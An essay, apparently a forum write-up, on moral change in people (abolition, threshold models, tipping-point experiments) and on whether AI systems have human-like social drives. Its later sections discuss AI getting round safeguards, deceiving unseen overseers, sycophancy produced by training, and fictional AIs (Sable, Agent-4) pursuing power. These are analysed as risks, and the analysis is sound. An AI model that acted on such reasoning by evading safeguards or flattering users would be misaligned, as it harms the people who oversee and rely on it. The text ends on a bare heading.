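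Anderson argues that the philosophical methods of white abolitionists had little effect on slaveholders. Slaveholders accepted the Golden Rule and the equality of souls before God, but denied that either meant what abolitionists said it did. Asking them to imagine changing places with a slave didn't help, because they thought the two races differed in ways that justified treating them differently. Many abolitionists also shared their belief in racial hierarchy and the authority of the Bible, so bringing principles and judgments into balance didn't clearly favour either side. Anderson opens her lecture with Brisbane, a slaveholding minister. In 1835 an argument by the philosopher Francis Wayland shook him, but at first he went on justifying slavery.

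Her best example of bias is the French philosopher Condorcet, who agreed with the abolitionists. In the Prindle Institute interview *Learning From History with Elizabeth Anderson* (2018), she describes how he argued that both women and slaves were being denied their rights. He wanted women to have theirs at once. But he worried that freeing slaves immediately would ruin their owners and the economy, so he proposed a scheme under which most people born into slavery would remain slaves for decades. If reasoning carries people along like Singer's escalator, it did not carry Condorcet as far as immediate emancipation. In Britain, William Wilberforce and the philosopher William Paley also wanted slavery to end gradually, according to *Those who wish to see the slave system decline*.

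Anderson thinks that contention corrected these biases. By contention she means complaining about the rules, demanding that others change them, and stopping them from working as usual. Abolitionists organised petitions and boycotted sugar. Enslaved people broke tools, left plantations without a pass, wrote about what had happened to them, and escaped. Anderson points out that slaves kept escaping to the North, while no stream of free workers went south to be enslaved. This was powerful evidence that the slaveholders were wrong about whether slaves or free workers were better off.

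Contention works in two ways. In v′ = F(s, i, r), an escape changes i, the information people have, because they learn something about slavery from it. A boycott or a mass petition also changes r, because a sugar merchant learns from it what his neighbours will think of him. Anderson's examples include both. She says that during the American civil rights movement, northern businesses pressed their southern branches to desegregate because they were starting to look bad. This social pressure may have changed what the businesses did without changing what their owners valued.

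The history of British abolition fits Anderson's argument less neatly. The voters and members of Parliament who turned against the slave trade lived thousands of miles from the plantations, and most of what they knew about slavery came from books, pamphlets and speeches. Resistance by those who suffer also can't be the only thing that corrects moral bias, because Parliament protected cattle in 1822 even though cattle can't petition anyone. Anderson could reply that campaigners contended on the animals' behalf, but then something other than the victims' resistance must have changed the campaigners' minds.

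This suggests the best reply for those who emphasize individual reasoning. Enslaved people had resisted for as long as the slave trade had existed, about three hundred years, and most free people took no notice. Every Quaker in Philadelphia in 1738 had access to evidence that slaves didn't accept slavery, but only Lay took it seriously. So contention can only change the minds of people who are prepared to see a conflict between what it shows them and what they already value. An escaped slave's scars would not have troubled a northerner who thought slaves deserved whatever their masters did to them.

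Anderson's own criticism of Condorcet also relies on noticing an inconsistency. She compares his treatment of women with his treatment of slaves, finds no good reason for the difference, and concludes that he was biased. This moral consistency reasoning works, but Condorcet apparently didn't apply it to himself, and most people are probably worse at examining themselves this way than he was.

### One hundred people and their thresholds

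The sociologist Mark Granovetter showed in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978) that even if a few people reach a view alone, they can have an enormous effect or almost none, depending on how readily the people around them join in.

A person's threshold is the number of others who must do something before he will do it too. Granovetter imagined 100 people in a square who might start a riot, but we can suppose instead that they are deciding whether to speak out against slavery. One has a threshold of 0, another 1, another 2, and so on up to 99.

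The person with a threshold of 0 speaks out first. That is enough for the person at 1 to speak, those two are enough for the person at 2, and so on until all 100 have spoken. In general, if n people have spoken by one moment, the number who will have spoken by the next is the number whose thresholds are n or lower. The process stops when nobody new speaks.

Suppose the person with a threshold of 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, so that two people have a threshold of 2 and nobody has a threshold of 1. The person with a threshold of 0 still speaks out, but nobody follows because everyone else is waiting for at least two people to speak out. The average threshold rises only from 49.50 to 49.51, but the number of people who speak out falls from 100 to 1.

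A visitor would think that the first crowd contained 100 abolitionists and the second contained one crank. Granovetter concluded that it is risky to infer what individuals are like from what a group does. Lay's failure in 1738 therefore doesn't show that his listeners were much more attached to slavery than the people who joined Clarkson fifty years later, and the vote of 1807 doesn't show that 283 members of Parliament had strong convictions about slavery.

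The model shows why someone willing to act alone can be indispensable. If nobody has a threshold of 0, nobody acts, however many people have a threshold of 1. Granovetter calculated how often this would happen if crowds of 100 formed at random in a city where 1 per cent of people had each threshold from 0 to 99. About 37 per cent of crowds (0.99 to the power of 100) would contain nobody with a threshold of 0.

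It also gives a partial answer to Anderson. An argument that had almost no effect on average opinion could still matter a great deal if it reached the right person. In the second crowd, persuading one of the two people at 2 to wait for only one companion would raise the final number from 1 to 100, even though surveys taken just before and after the argument would find almost no change in the crowd's opinions.

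Friends can slow the process down. Suppose each person gives friends twice as much weight as strangers. If a man with a threshold of 1 per cent has 20 friends in the crowd and only one stranger has spoken out, he in effect sees one speaker among 120 people, or 0.83 per cent, so he keeps quiet. In Granovetter's simulations, such friendships usually stopped the first crowd at one person.

The exact arithmetic depends on simplifying assumptions. Granovetter assumed that everyone knows what everyone else is doing, responds to all of them, and has only two options, and that thresholds stay fixed unless something outside the model changes them. Real people are less predictable, and Macy and Evtushenko (2020) found that a little randomness in individual behaviour can make a group's behaviour less sensitive to small changes in who belongs to it. In the second crowd, someone with a threshold of 2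 might speak out early on a whim, and the process would start again.

Granovetter didn't try to explain why people have the thresholds they have. Someone might speak out first because she can't bear a conflict among her values, because she has little to lose, or because she imagines her dead teacher would approve. His model doesn't distinguish among these reasons. It also describes only what people do, and they can believe something long before they say it. Bentham reached his view of homosexuality without needing others to share it, but his threshold for publishing it was so high that he never did.

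### The committed minority

In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (2018), Damon Centola, Joshua Becker and colleagues tested how large a minority has to be to change what everyone else does. They recruited 194 people online and put them into ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, the computer paired people at random and showed each pair a picture of a face. Both people typed a name for it, and they earned money if the names matched and lost money if they didn't. Every group soon settled on one name.

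The researchers then added confederates who stuck to a different name. In the five groups where confederates made up less than 25 per cent, they failed every time, and on average only 6 per cent of the other members were using the new name at the end. In the other five groups, where confederates made up 25 to 31 per cent, most of the other members switched every time. With minorities of 25 to 27 per cent, between 72 and 100 per cent of the other members switched. In one pair of groups, the minority that succeeded had just one more confederate than the minority that failed.

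The participants' only reason to prefer one name to another was to match their partners. Centola and colleagues could predict 80 per cent of their choices by assuming that they chose the name most likely to pay, judging by about the last dozen rounds. A group can therefore replace one convention with another without anyone being persuaded that the new one is better.

Opposing slavery had higher stakes than the naming game. A planter who gave up his slaves lost a fortune, and a Quaker who merely called for it could lose his friends. Centola and colleagues expect emotional commitments to make people more resistant to change in real life, though in their simulations, overturning a convention that people were biased towards took only a slightly larger minority. They also stress that 25 per cent isn't a universal threshold. The twelve men who met in a printing shop were far less than a quarter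 of Britain, but people respond to those they meet, and ten determined members could make up a quarter of a Quaker meeting of forty. This may be one reason small religious communities turned against slavery before whole countries did, though the experiment didn't test this.

The experiment can't show how a committed minority forms, because the researchers created theirs by giving instructions. Lay and Clarkson are interesting because they opposed slavery without such instructions.

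### How far the comparison with science holds

Anderson thinks that moral disagreement can work somewhat like scientific disagreement, in which opponents can often agree on an experiment that would show who is right. She thinks that contention stops powerful people from assuming that everyone is happy, much as blind trials stop researchers' hopes from influencing the results. In a 2023 talk, *Pragmatism and Moral Progress*, she argued that when a society changes its norms through learning or discovery, we have reason to believe that the new norms are better.

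The parallel works well for the factual part of the dispute. Slaveholders claimed that their slaves were contented, and the escapes showed that many weren't. But a slaveholder could admit this and still say that a slave's happiness counted for less than his own, which no escape could refute. A question like the one Bentham asked about skin colour might have challenged that view, but only if the slaveholder cared whether he could answer it.

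The comparison with scientific discovery also fails on the question of what would have happened without particular people. Scientists often make the same discovery independently, so if one had died young, another would probably have made it a few years later. The writer Adam Hochschild says that if there was a single moment when the antislavery movement became inevitable, it was when Clarkson sat down by the road at Wades Mill. The historian Christopher Leslie Brown, in *Making Sense of Moral Change*, instead explains the movement's timing by the American Revolution and its aftermath. According to the podcast 80,000 Hours, he believes that abolitionism might easily never have taken off.

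Brown's view seems more plausible, because the arguments against slavery existed long before the movement did. Free people repeatedly concluded that slavery was wrong, in Germantown in 1688, in Barbados some decades later, and on the road from Cambridge in 1785. These conclusions weren't fully independent, since Quakers were involved nearly every time. Still, if Clarkson had lost the competition, someone else would probably have become just as troubled by the slave trade eventually, though it is much less certain that anyone would have found eleven others ready to meet in a printing shop and start a movement.

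## What AI systems have in place of human social drives

1a3orn used an account of how people find their values to make a point about AI. In many stories about dangerous AI, a system works out what it values by looking only at itself, and treats the safeguards around it as something to overcome. 1a3orn thought these stories repeated a mistake that people make about themselves. A system's surroundings would probably affect its conclusions too, and since the safeguards are part of those surroundings, the system might come to share its overseers' values to some extent, which is what its developers are trying to achieve. 1a3orn called the argument speculative and wasn't sure how much of it to believe.

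Raemon replied that AI systems lack the machinery that makes people care about one another's reactions. Systems descended from large language models, the programs behind chatbots, might do something similar for a while because they "vaguely ape human tendencies". But Raemon argued that imitating humans can make a system only so intelligent. A far more capable system would work in some other way, and Raemon didn't expect it to give itself social drives.

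In another comment, Raemon compared developers to parents who bring up a child in an ideology that isn't good for it. Such a child often grows up loving its parents but still gets away from them as a teenager. Raemon thought that developers, unlike parents, can't rely on empathy and family attachment, though they can run a million copies of a young system and see how it reacts.

Raemon's prediction that the imitation will fade doesn't follow from the limits of imitation alone. A system could surpass people at mathematics and keep habits it picked up from human text, just as a woman can become a far better chess player than her parents and keep the table manners they taught her. Whether the system keeps those habits depends largely on what its later training rewards. Raemon expects developers to keep pushing for systems that solve problems relentlessly, and that training might well wear the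 habits away.

The commenter who had brought up Bentham agreed with Raemon about the mechanism but had a separate worry about whose values would be absorbed. The commenter expected an AI system's equivalent of social life to be mostly other AI systems and material from the internet, neither of which pulls strongly towards human interests. If so, a system that perfectly absorbed the values around it could still end up with the wrong ones.

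### Why people expect minds to be kind

Byrnes agrees that the machinery is missing from most designs, and in *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa* he argues that people find this hard to imagine because Approval Reward is so much a part of their own minds. As an example, he cites the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who wrote that if we are trying to help some creatures and they really dislike the way we are doing it, normal people would say we should try something else. Byrnes agrees that they would, and thinks Approval Reward is the reason. Without it, a machine trying to cure a disease would have no particular reason to care that its patients objected, unless they could get in its way. It would also have no reason to be corrigible, meaning willing to let people correct it or switch it off.

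Byrnes makes a similar argument about rules. He guesses that about 99 per cent of people follow and enforce norms for the norms' own sake, which gives them a realistic chance of catching those who don't. He expects the share among future human-level AI systems to be zero.

Byrnes thinks rewarding good behaviour wouldn't solve the problem. Suppose an engineer secretly presses a reward button whenever she notices her robot following the rules. He thinks the robot would learn to want her to notice it following them, rather than become proud of following them, and would break them when she wasn't looking. She can reward only what she sees, whereas Approval Reward, on his theory, also responds to a person's own thoughts, such as a plan to lie.

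Whether an AI system has anything like human social drives depends on how people build it. Language models behave to some extent as if they had Approval Reward, which Byrnes attributes to their imitation of humans. He doesn't know whether the resemblance will last, and takes no position because he doesn't think language models can reach human-level general intelligence. Many AI developers are betting that they can. Systems that learn mainly by trial and error, from a reward that programmers define, would have Approval Reward only if the programmers wrote it in, and nobody yet knows how. Byrnes can't see any way to fit Approval Reward into a system that just maximises a fixed measure of how good the world is.

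Byrnes claims that many disagreements about how hard it will be to make AI safe come down to whether future systems will have something like Approval Reward. He doesn't conclude that AI is bound to be ruthless, but he doesn't present Approval Reward as the solution either. When a reader asked whether an AI system might learn to fool people or tamper with its own sense of approval, Byrnes answered that he had "strong concerns" that Approval Reward wouldn't work in such a system, but no proof that it couldn't.

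Another reader reported replacing the imagined person whose approval mattered to them with a fictional character of their own choosing. The reader then began to feel proud of selfish acts, and the deaths of loved ones stopped hurting much. This is one person's story, and nobody can check it. But a machine that could edit its own code might find such a substitution much easier, and an imagined audience can't do much to restrain someone who picked it to suit their own desires.

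### Building an AI system that cares what people think

In a 2026 essay, *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes asks what to do if someone works out how the brain produces intelligence and builds a machine on the same principles. He would start from sympathy and approval, and leave out the human drives to enjoy an enemy's suffering and to pick fights.

A person moved only by sympathy might be tempted to drug an unhappy friend. Similarly, a very powerful AI system that wanted only to increase people's pleasure might strap everyone to a table and give them heroin. Byrnes hopes that Approval Reward would hold such a system back, as he thinks it holds people back. But the desire for approval is dangerous too, because a system far cleverer than people could brainwash them into admiring it.

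Byrnes therefore distinguishes two ways people come to take pride in something. On the "person-first" route, Bob might become a proud wine connoisseur because his friends admire connoisseurs. On the "desire-first" route, he might already love wine, come to admire other people who love it, and end up proud of being like them.

Byrnes distrusts the person-first route for AI. Suppose Hugh approves of honesty and trains a system by approving of its answers. Some of the answers he approves of will be honest, and others will only seem honest to him. So the system will probably learn to seem honest, which is also easier to learn than honesty.

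Byrnes prefers to start with a dislike of being confused. A system with this dislike, plus some Approval Reward, might come to admire people who think clearly and to take pride in working out the truth and sharing it. He explains his own scruples about honesty this way. He says he hates the idea of being caught in a lie, even one the other person wouldn't mind, but is hardly bothered when he annoys people by disagreeing with them, if he is confident he's right. In another 2026 essay, *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics*, he gives pride in one's honesty as a human example of acting for immediate approval, because the pleasant feeling comes with the thought of being honest and doesn't depend on any later result.

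Byrnes tentatively wants a "truth-seeking disagreeable nerd AGI" (artificial general intelligence). That sounds more like the Bentham of the LessWrong objection than like the person 1a3orn described, whose friends decide what she believes. The resemblance is limited, because disliking confusion isn't the same as disliking conflicts among one's values, and approval would still be part of the design. Still, Byrnes is the main advocate of the social account, and he doesn't want a machine's conclusions to depend mainly on what its friends would say.

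Nobody has built such a system, and Byrnes himself worries that the plan is too convoluted to keep working in a world very different from the one it was designed for. But we can examine the systems that people already use.

### What text and ratings put into a language model

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text, most of it written by people. *A Brief Explainer on the Simplest Form of AI Alignment* (2025) points out that this stage, called pretraining, doesn't produce a very useful machine by itself. Developers next train the model on examples of requests and good responses, so that it answers questions instead of continuing them. The model then writes pairs of answers, and people choose the better answer in each pair. Developers train a second program to predict these choices, and adjust the model so that the program gives its answers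 higher scores. Some developers use another model instead of people to compare the answers.

Pretraining could give a model something like social modelling. Human writing is full of people who flatter, apologise, take offence and feel proud of themselves, and a model can't predict what they will write next without learning some of the patterns in how people react to one another. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that models learn concepts such as honesty and helpfulness this way, early enough for later training to use them. Evolution, by contrast, couldn't make our ancestors care about spreading their genes as such, because they had no concept of genes. Carlsmith acknowledges that a system can understand honesty without being motivated by it, but he thinks a concept is more likely to shape a model's behaviour if the model already has it when the ratings begin.

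The ratings look even more like approval, and they can easily teach a model sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear. Suppose that raters who see two equally good answers choose the one that agrees with the user 60 per cent of the time. Developers commonly turn such choices into scores with the formula

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

where P is the chance that raters choose the first answer and d is the difference between the two scores. With P at 0.6, agreeing with the user is worth about 0.41 points. Training then favours answers with high scores, but with a penalty for moving far from how the model answered before. If training achieved the best possible balance between the two, it would multiply the odds of an agreeing answer by e^(d/β), where β is the strength of the penalty. A model that used to agree half the time would now agree 69 per cent of the time if β were 0.5, and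 98 per cent of the time if it were 0.1.

Real training doesn't reach this ideal balance, and raters also mark down wrong answers, so these figures only illustrate how a mild preference among raters could become an almost invariable habit in the model.

OpenAI's GPT-4o is a well-known example of a model that flatters its users. *Lecture4 alignment*, from a course at the University of California, San Diego, calls it "sycophantic" and explains this the same way it explains why Instagram and TikTok recommend whatever users have already liked. Nobody supposes that a video feed wants its users to think well of it. The same process could lead a model to flatter its users without wanting their approval, so flattery alone is poor evidence that a model has anything like Approval Reward.

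Ratings also differ from approval in their timing. A person gets approval and disapproval all her life, and on Byrnes's account her brain soon unlearns desires that no longer bring any reward. A language model usually stops learning from ratings before its public release. A user's annoyance at an answer can affect the rest of the conversation, but it doesn't change the model itself unless the developers later use the exchange for training. In terms of v′ = F(s, i, r), the raters' reactions have become part of s, the values and temperament that a model brings to a conversation, and are no longer part of r, the reactions it might anticipate there.

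A sycophantic model may still respond to r. If a user mentions that she thinks eating pork is fine and the model then gives a softer answer about pigs, it may be adjusting to her likely reaction. But her opinion is also information, as the majority's answers were for Asch's students, and a model might reasonably give it some weight.

Experimenters can separate the two more easily with a model than with a person. They could show it a moral question along with the answers of seven other models, and tell it that each of those models had picked its answer by tossing a coin, which would make the answers worthless as evidence. If the model still moved towards the majority, it would be conforming or copying, and the experimenters could tell which by varying whether the seven would see its reply. They could run the test thousands of times from the same starting point, changing only the social setting,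 which nobody could do with Bentham. Even so, the results would only show what the model writes, not that it values anything.

Carlsmith doubts that safety requires human-like motives. He thinks a system can follow instructions safely if it reliably rejects dangerous options, even if the internal process that makes it do so is strange. Image classifiers make mistakes no human would make but are still reliable enough for many uses. His view seems right for systems whose mistakes people can catch and correct. But he says that depending on strange motives in systems cleverer than we are would be extremely dangerous, partly because their behavior in new situations would be harder to predict.

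### Conventions among models

The commenter who brought up Bentham expected AI systems to interact mostly with one another. In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2024), Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli studied such interaction by having copies of a language model play a naming game much like the one Centola and colleagues used with people. The copies picked names from a fixed list, and each could see a record of its earlier rounds.

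Groups of Llama-3-70B-Instruct, a model from Meta, settled on shared names without anyone telling them which name to use. The choice was often far from random. All 40 groups chose M over Q, X over Y, and Alice over Bob. Between F and J, 24 of the 40 groups chose F, but coin tosses would produce a split at least that uneven about a quarter of the time. When the models could use any letter, they favoured A from the start, and A became the convention.

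A small bias in each copy can have a large effect on the group. If each of 24 players picks M with a probability of 0.6, M will be the more popular name in the first round about 79 per cent of the time. Players who remember meeting M are then more likely to use it again, so the lead tends to grow.

The experiment shows that a group of models can arrive at a norm with no human involved, and that the norm can come from a bias they all share. It doesn't show that models care about one another's approval, because no value was at stake in the choice between Q and M and the models matched each other because the game rewarded it. People in a crowd differ, as Granovetter's 100 people did, so one unusual person can act first and prompt others to follow. A hundred copies of one model have much the same dispositions, so if the model isn't inclined to speak out alone, as Benjamin Lay did, there may be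 no copy that will.

### Two million agents on Moltbook

Moltbook is a discussion site like Reddit, except that AI agents write the posts and comments and vote on them. An agent here is a language model with software that lets it pursue tasks by itself. The site opened in late January 2026 and, according to *Let There Be Claws* (2026), reported more than 1.5 million sign-ups by 2 February. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) puts the number of registered agents at over two million.

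Some of the agents' behavior looks like a response to approval. *MoltNet* (2026) followed 148,000 of them over a month and found that they posted more after one of their posts got many upvotes. Their later posts also moved away from the personality in their profiles. The agents converged on the norms of particular communities and objected when others broke them. Hostile early comments made later replies in the same thread more hostile, though agents usually stopped replying rather than continue a quarrel.

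An upvote, however, doesn't retrain the model behind an agent. It can affect the agent only if the agent's software includes the score in the text that the model reads, and a model that has learned from human writing might then continue as a popular poster would. An agent might also post more and collect more upvotes during a busy spell, without either causing the other. Few agents can have had much approval to respond to. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) cites a study in which the top tenth of posts received 96.64 per cent of all upvotes.

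Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026), in *Form Without Function*, were much more sceptical. They concluded that the agents reproduced the form of social media but that its social layer "largely fails to emerge". They analysed about 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments from the site's first 40 days, and found that 64.6 per cent of comments had no argumentative connection to the post they answered. Nearly all the agents (97.9 per cent) never posted in a community that matched their profile, and in 92.5 per cent of communities, every topic came up about equally often.

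The figure for comments is less damning than it sounds, because many comments on human sites are jokes or thanks. The researchers also found, more tellingly, that agents ignored the site's advice to upvote good posts and stay on topic until it became an explicit step in the checklist that their software carried out. The agents apparently needed an instruction to follow norms that people who want to fit in would pick up from a hint.

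Both studies found that agents paid little attention to their own profiles, but their findings on norms differ, perhaps because they counted different things. An agent that copies the style of the posts it has just read will seem to be adopting a community's norms, even if it doesn't respond to whether the community approves. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) similarly warns that many agents reacting separately to the same popular posts can appear to be talking to one another. On this evidence, the agents certainly influenced one another's text, but there is little sign that anything like a desire for approval was responsible. That fits Raemon's view that models only mimic human social behaviour, at least for the models and software in use on Moltbook in early 2026.

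The site also supports some of the commenter's worry about company. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* cites Manik's finding that 18.4 per cent of posts on the site, which had no human participants or central moderators, contained language encouraging action. Zerhoudi and colleagues found agents discussing how to break into computers, and leaking passwords and access keys. Humans had set up the agents and written much of the text their models learned from, but the agents' audience on the site was other machines.

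### Who the audience is

If future AI systems form their values largely by anticipating reactions, as 1a3orn thought they might, that would be good news as long as people are the ones reacting. A system would have a reason to notice when people disliked what it was doing, even in cases its designers had not foreseen. It could also change as people changed, whereas a system with fixed goals would resist. Byrnes thinks developers would have an advantage over parents, because developers can choose whom a system admires, while parents can't stop their teenagers from coming to admire terrible people.

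Such a system would share our mistakes, though. One that sought the approval of respectable Englishmen in 1785 would have told Bentham that his essay was an outrage. Byrnes leans toward having AI systems care directly about people but not about animals, and letting animals benefit as much as people want them to. He expects that people will mostly want this when it requires no sacrifice from them. But Bentham's draft law on cruelty went further than most people of his time wanted, and a system that valued animals only as much as its audience did could not have helped him write it out of concern for the animals.

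The same responsiveness would lead a system to flatter, since agreeing is often the quickest way to get approval. Its values could also drift if its audience changed. A system that deals mostly with other AI systems would learn what gets their approval, and if they are copies of the same model, they may share a bias and reinforce it. Its values could then move away from people's simply because people had become a small part of its audience, even if they had never lost an argument with it.

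Even if an AI system wanted people's approval, that desire might stop restraining it if it became much more powerful than they are. In a dialogue by Byrnes, a pessimist argues that people are honest partly because someone might catch them lying, whereas a superintelligent system could tell lies nobody would ever detect. An optimist replies that people also want to look good to Jesus or a cartoon character, whom they can't deceive or brainwash. Byrnes ends up thinking that this kind of pride can survive a large power imbalance, but only if the system acquires it in the right way, which is why he prefers the desire-first route.

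The reader who swapped in a fictional character seems to have replaced the imagined audience, which makes the optimist's reply less reassuring. Developers who wanted to rely on approval would have to protect both the system's wish to please and its idea of whom it should please. They would also want it to care about something besides approval, such as whether its answers are true, so that it had a reason to disagree when its audience was wrong.

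## Whether AI systems would resolve conflicts among their own values

An AI system might also revise its values with no audience in mind. Raemon's scenario, to which 1a3orn was replying, is about Sable, the fictional AI in Yudkowsky and Soares's book. Training has left Sable with a jumble of tendencies and no single goal. It tends not to disobey or escape confinement, but it also tends to keep trying new strategies when success seems unlikely.

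At first Sable thinks very fast but isn't especially wise or introspective. It follows instructions reasonably well, though more resources would help it with almost any task. Later, after more time to examine itself, it notices that some of its goals conflict and that it loses out as a result, which Raemon calls "dutch-booking itself". (A Dutch book is a set of bets, accepted one at a time, that together guarantee a loss.) Sable therefore works out what it wants overall, and sees that its makers' safeguards don't fit with that.

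Raemon compares Sable to someone who wants ice cream but also wants to lose weight, have fun and feel respectable. This person will either eat the ice cream today or leave it, and could become consistent about it in several ways in the long run. The pressure on Sable to change comes from its own values, not from the reactions it expects.

### A money pump

Suppose an AI agent does the same job every day and can use any of three programs, A, B or C. Training has given it drives for speed, accuracy and saving money, and these drives rank the programs differently.

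| Drive | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | A | B | C |
| Accuracy | B | C | A |
| Low cost | C | A | B |

Each ranking is consistent. But suppose the agent prefers whichever program does better on two of the three. Then it prefers A to B because A is faster and cheaper, B to C because B is faster and more accurate, and C to A because C is more accurate and cheaper.

Suppose that switching costs $1, and that the agent thinks each improvement is worth the price. It starts with C and pays $1 to switch to B, then $1 to switch to A, then $1 to switch to C. It now has the program it started with and $3 less. With $100, it can complete this circuit 33 times. Philosophers call this a money pump, except that they usually imagine a trader exploiting the agent.

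An agent that noticed this would have a good reason to change something, but it could stop the loss by reversing any one of its three preferences. If it came to prefer A to C, it would rank the programs A, B, C, which is their order by speed. Reversing its preference between A and B would give the ranking by accuracy, and reversing its preference between B and C would give the ranking by cost. Each change saves the same $3 a circuit, so the loss gives the agent no reason to favor one drive over the others. The agent could also keep all three preferences and refuse to buy back a program it had given up. It would then stop at A after two payments, although it still preferred C.

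Sable could likewise end its conflict between obeying and persisting by deciding that obedience always comes first. It would then no longer lose anything by wavering between the two. Raemon therefore needs a reason beyond the losses from inconsistency to predict that Sable will turn against its makers.

### Panickssery's and Johnston's objections

Nina Panickssery objected in the comments that a system can be very good at pursuing various goals without having a unified goal. Raemon replied that nobody had said Sable would start out coherent, and that coherence could come much later. On this view, Sable first turns against people because it is relentless, a trait developers produce by putting strong pressure on a system to solve problems. If the system is also clever enough, it will eventually try to get around its safeguards because doing so would help it solve those problems. A company could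 decline to build such a system, but Raemon expects a competitor to build it anyway because it would be more useful.

Panickssery agreed that future systems will be good at getting round safeguards but questioned whether they would want to, since developers can make choices at every stage that push a model towards not wanting to harm people. Panickssery also complained that Raemon conflated three things: thinking better, acting more effectively, and merging all one's drives into a single goal for the world. The agent with three programs illustrates the complaint. If it gave speed, accuracy and cost fixed weights and added up the scores, nobody could pump money out of it, and it would still care about all three.

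Raemon answered that a system that fell short of perfect rationality wouldn't be at the limit of capability, and that it would notice and correct its poor performance. The first claim is true by definition, so it can't show that real systems will get near the limit. The second is more substantial. Raemon thinks that if something is possible, and some process steers towards it while nothing steers away, it will probably happen in time. Panickssery pointed out that people are trying to make sure superintelligence doesn't kill everyone, and nobody is trying to make it do so, so the same reasoning would predict a good outcome. That objection seems fair. Both arguments depend on which of the opposing pressures is stronger, and nobody in the thread measured either.

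In another LessWrong discussion, a sceptic noted that people who want to get things done earn money, learn about their subject and befriend powerful people, whereas people who want to sort out their own desires spend time reflecting, for example on long walks. Some who pursue inner harmony accomplish very little else. The best reply was that the need for coherence comes from tasks rather than minds, since a system running a six-month project has to keep aiming at the same result throughout. This is right, but the system only needs to be coherent about the project. An accountant can complete a flawless audit over several months while still having conflicting values about how pigs should be treated.

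David Johnston accepted that Sable might reorganise its goals but expected the result to be sensible. He argued that if its tendencies are reasonable by its makers' standards, including its sense of which priorities matter most, it should make reasonable trade-offs, which would rule out going to war with humanity. Raemon replied that this holds only if the makers had succeeded in giving it good values, while the story is about what happens if they fail. Johnston thought this dodged the question. He said the tendencies a system uses to reorganise its goals are probably among its simplest and most predictable, so getting them right should be ordinary engineering, done well before anyone has to outwit a hostile superintelligence. He worried more about drift, because it may be very hard for humans or machines to preserve values over generations.

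The money pump supports Johnston on one point. The loss doesn't favour any particular way of resolving the conflict, so the outcome depends on the tendencies the system already has. Raemon is much more pessimistic than Johnston on the separate question of whether developers can make those tendencies good enough.

### Conflicts that cost nothing

The dog owner who eats pork prefers keeping her dog to having a roast, and a roast to lentils. Her preferences are coherent in the sense that matters for a money pump, because no series of trades will leave her with the same dinner and less money. Her moral judgments about dogs and pigs are inconsistent, but this harms the pigs rather than her.

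A system that revised its values only to avoid losses would therefore have no reason to reconsider pigs. It wouldn't have reached Bentham's conclusion about animals either, because lawmakers lost very little by protecting people and leaving horses unprotected. So the motive in Raemon's scenario is quite different from value dissonance, which can trouble a person even when she loses nothing by being inconsistent.

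The instrumental motive also stops applying sooner. If the agent with three programs goes round the circle once a month, it loses $3 a month. If working out what it really wants would use $50 of computing time, the agent would need nearly a year and a half to recover the cost, so it might reasonably leave the conflict unresolved.

Human discomfort can fade too, and the research on meat suggests that people can relieve it by caring less. Carlsmith asks why someone who doesn't believe in an objective moral truth should keep looking for general principles once this becomes hard and uncomfortable. Such a person could stop and do whatever seems most intuitive in each case. An AI system could stop as well. In *AI 2027*, a fictional forecast, an AI called Agent-4 has many conflicting tendencies and can't tell which of its preferences are its real goals. It puts off most of these questions and designs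 a successor whose only goal is to make the world safe for Agent-4. The story illustrates how a very capable system could leave its value conflicts unresolved and pursue power first, since power is useful whatever it eventually decides to want.

### Would different minds reflect in the same way?

An AI system might also reflect because its old values give it no guidance in a new situation. A commenter on LessWrong argued that, for this reason, something like moral philosophy is "strongly convergent" among systems that can learn values.

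The commenter imagines a person with ordinary values, such as not stealing, not killing and being nice, who has to choose between charities. Her values don't help much, so she considers adopting utilitarianism, which does rank charities. But utilitarianism also has implications for stealing and killing, where she already has firm views. She looks for cases where the new principle conflicts with her old values, and each time she finds one, she can amend the principle, restrict it to questions about charity, or reject it. She may end up with a milder version, such as following whichever rules generally do the most good. The commenter argues that any learning system would do much the same if its goal was to handle new situations while changing its existing values as little as possible.

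If this is right, many kinds of minds could reflect without reaching similar conclusions. The commenter granted that an AI that valued only paperclips might philosophise about the ideal paperclip, and that this would never lead it to value people.

Another participant doubted that AI systems would share even our method. Moral reasoning feels easy to us, as seeing does, so we may underestimate how much evolution had to do to make it possible. An early AI system might apply its old values to a new situation in a way that looked terrible to us, and have no standard for judging this a failure. The first commenter asked why evolution would have favoured a particular style of philosophy, and thought it more likely that the style arises from learning itself. Neither had evidence, though researchers could get some by checking whether systems trained in one setting hesitate when their values fit a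 new setting badly.

The first commenter also hoped that an AI's values might partly overlap with ours, so that a small mistake in training wouldn't ruin everything. A third participant replied that values vary in many respects at once, so small differences can multiply. For example, if two ranges of values overlap by 90 per cent in each of 100 independent respects, the total overlap is 0.9 to the power of 100, or about 1 part in 38,000. The first commenter thought that even a tiny overlap might be enough, because a system that controlled a universe would need only a tiny fraction of its resources to keep some humans alive. But that assumes the system would divide its resources among its values roughly in proportion to their strength, instead of giving everything to the strongest.

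A commenter in a different discussion suggested that both humans and AI systems might conclude, after long reflection, that they should care only about themselves but cooperate with other strong agents because it benefits them. If people had already handed power to AI systems by then, the systems would cooperate with one another, and people would have nothing to offer them.

Bentham thought the law had neglected animals because nobody needed to fear them. He objected because he already thought pain was bad whoever felt it. A selfish AI system wouldn't have that premise, so it could ignore us without contradicting its own values.

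Someone who favoured giving AI human-like social instincts replied that cooperation doesn't require friendship or compassion. They added that a future without them still seemed bad, and that no amount of reflection was likely to change this. An agent's selfish wants depend on its innate drives, which can include compassion. This is a good reason to think about an AI system's starting values before encouraging it to reflect on them.

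### GPT-4o and the essays on Putin

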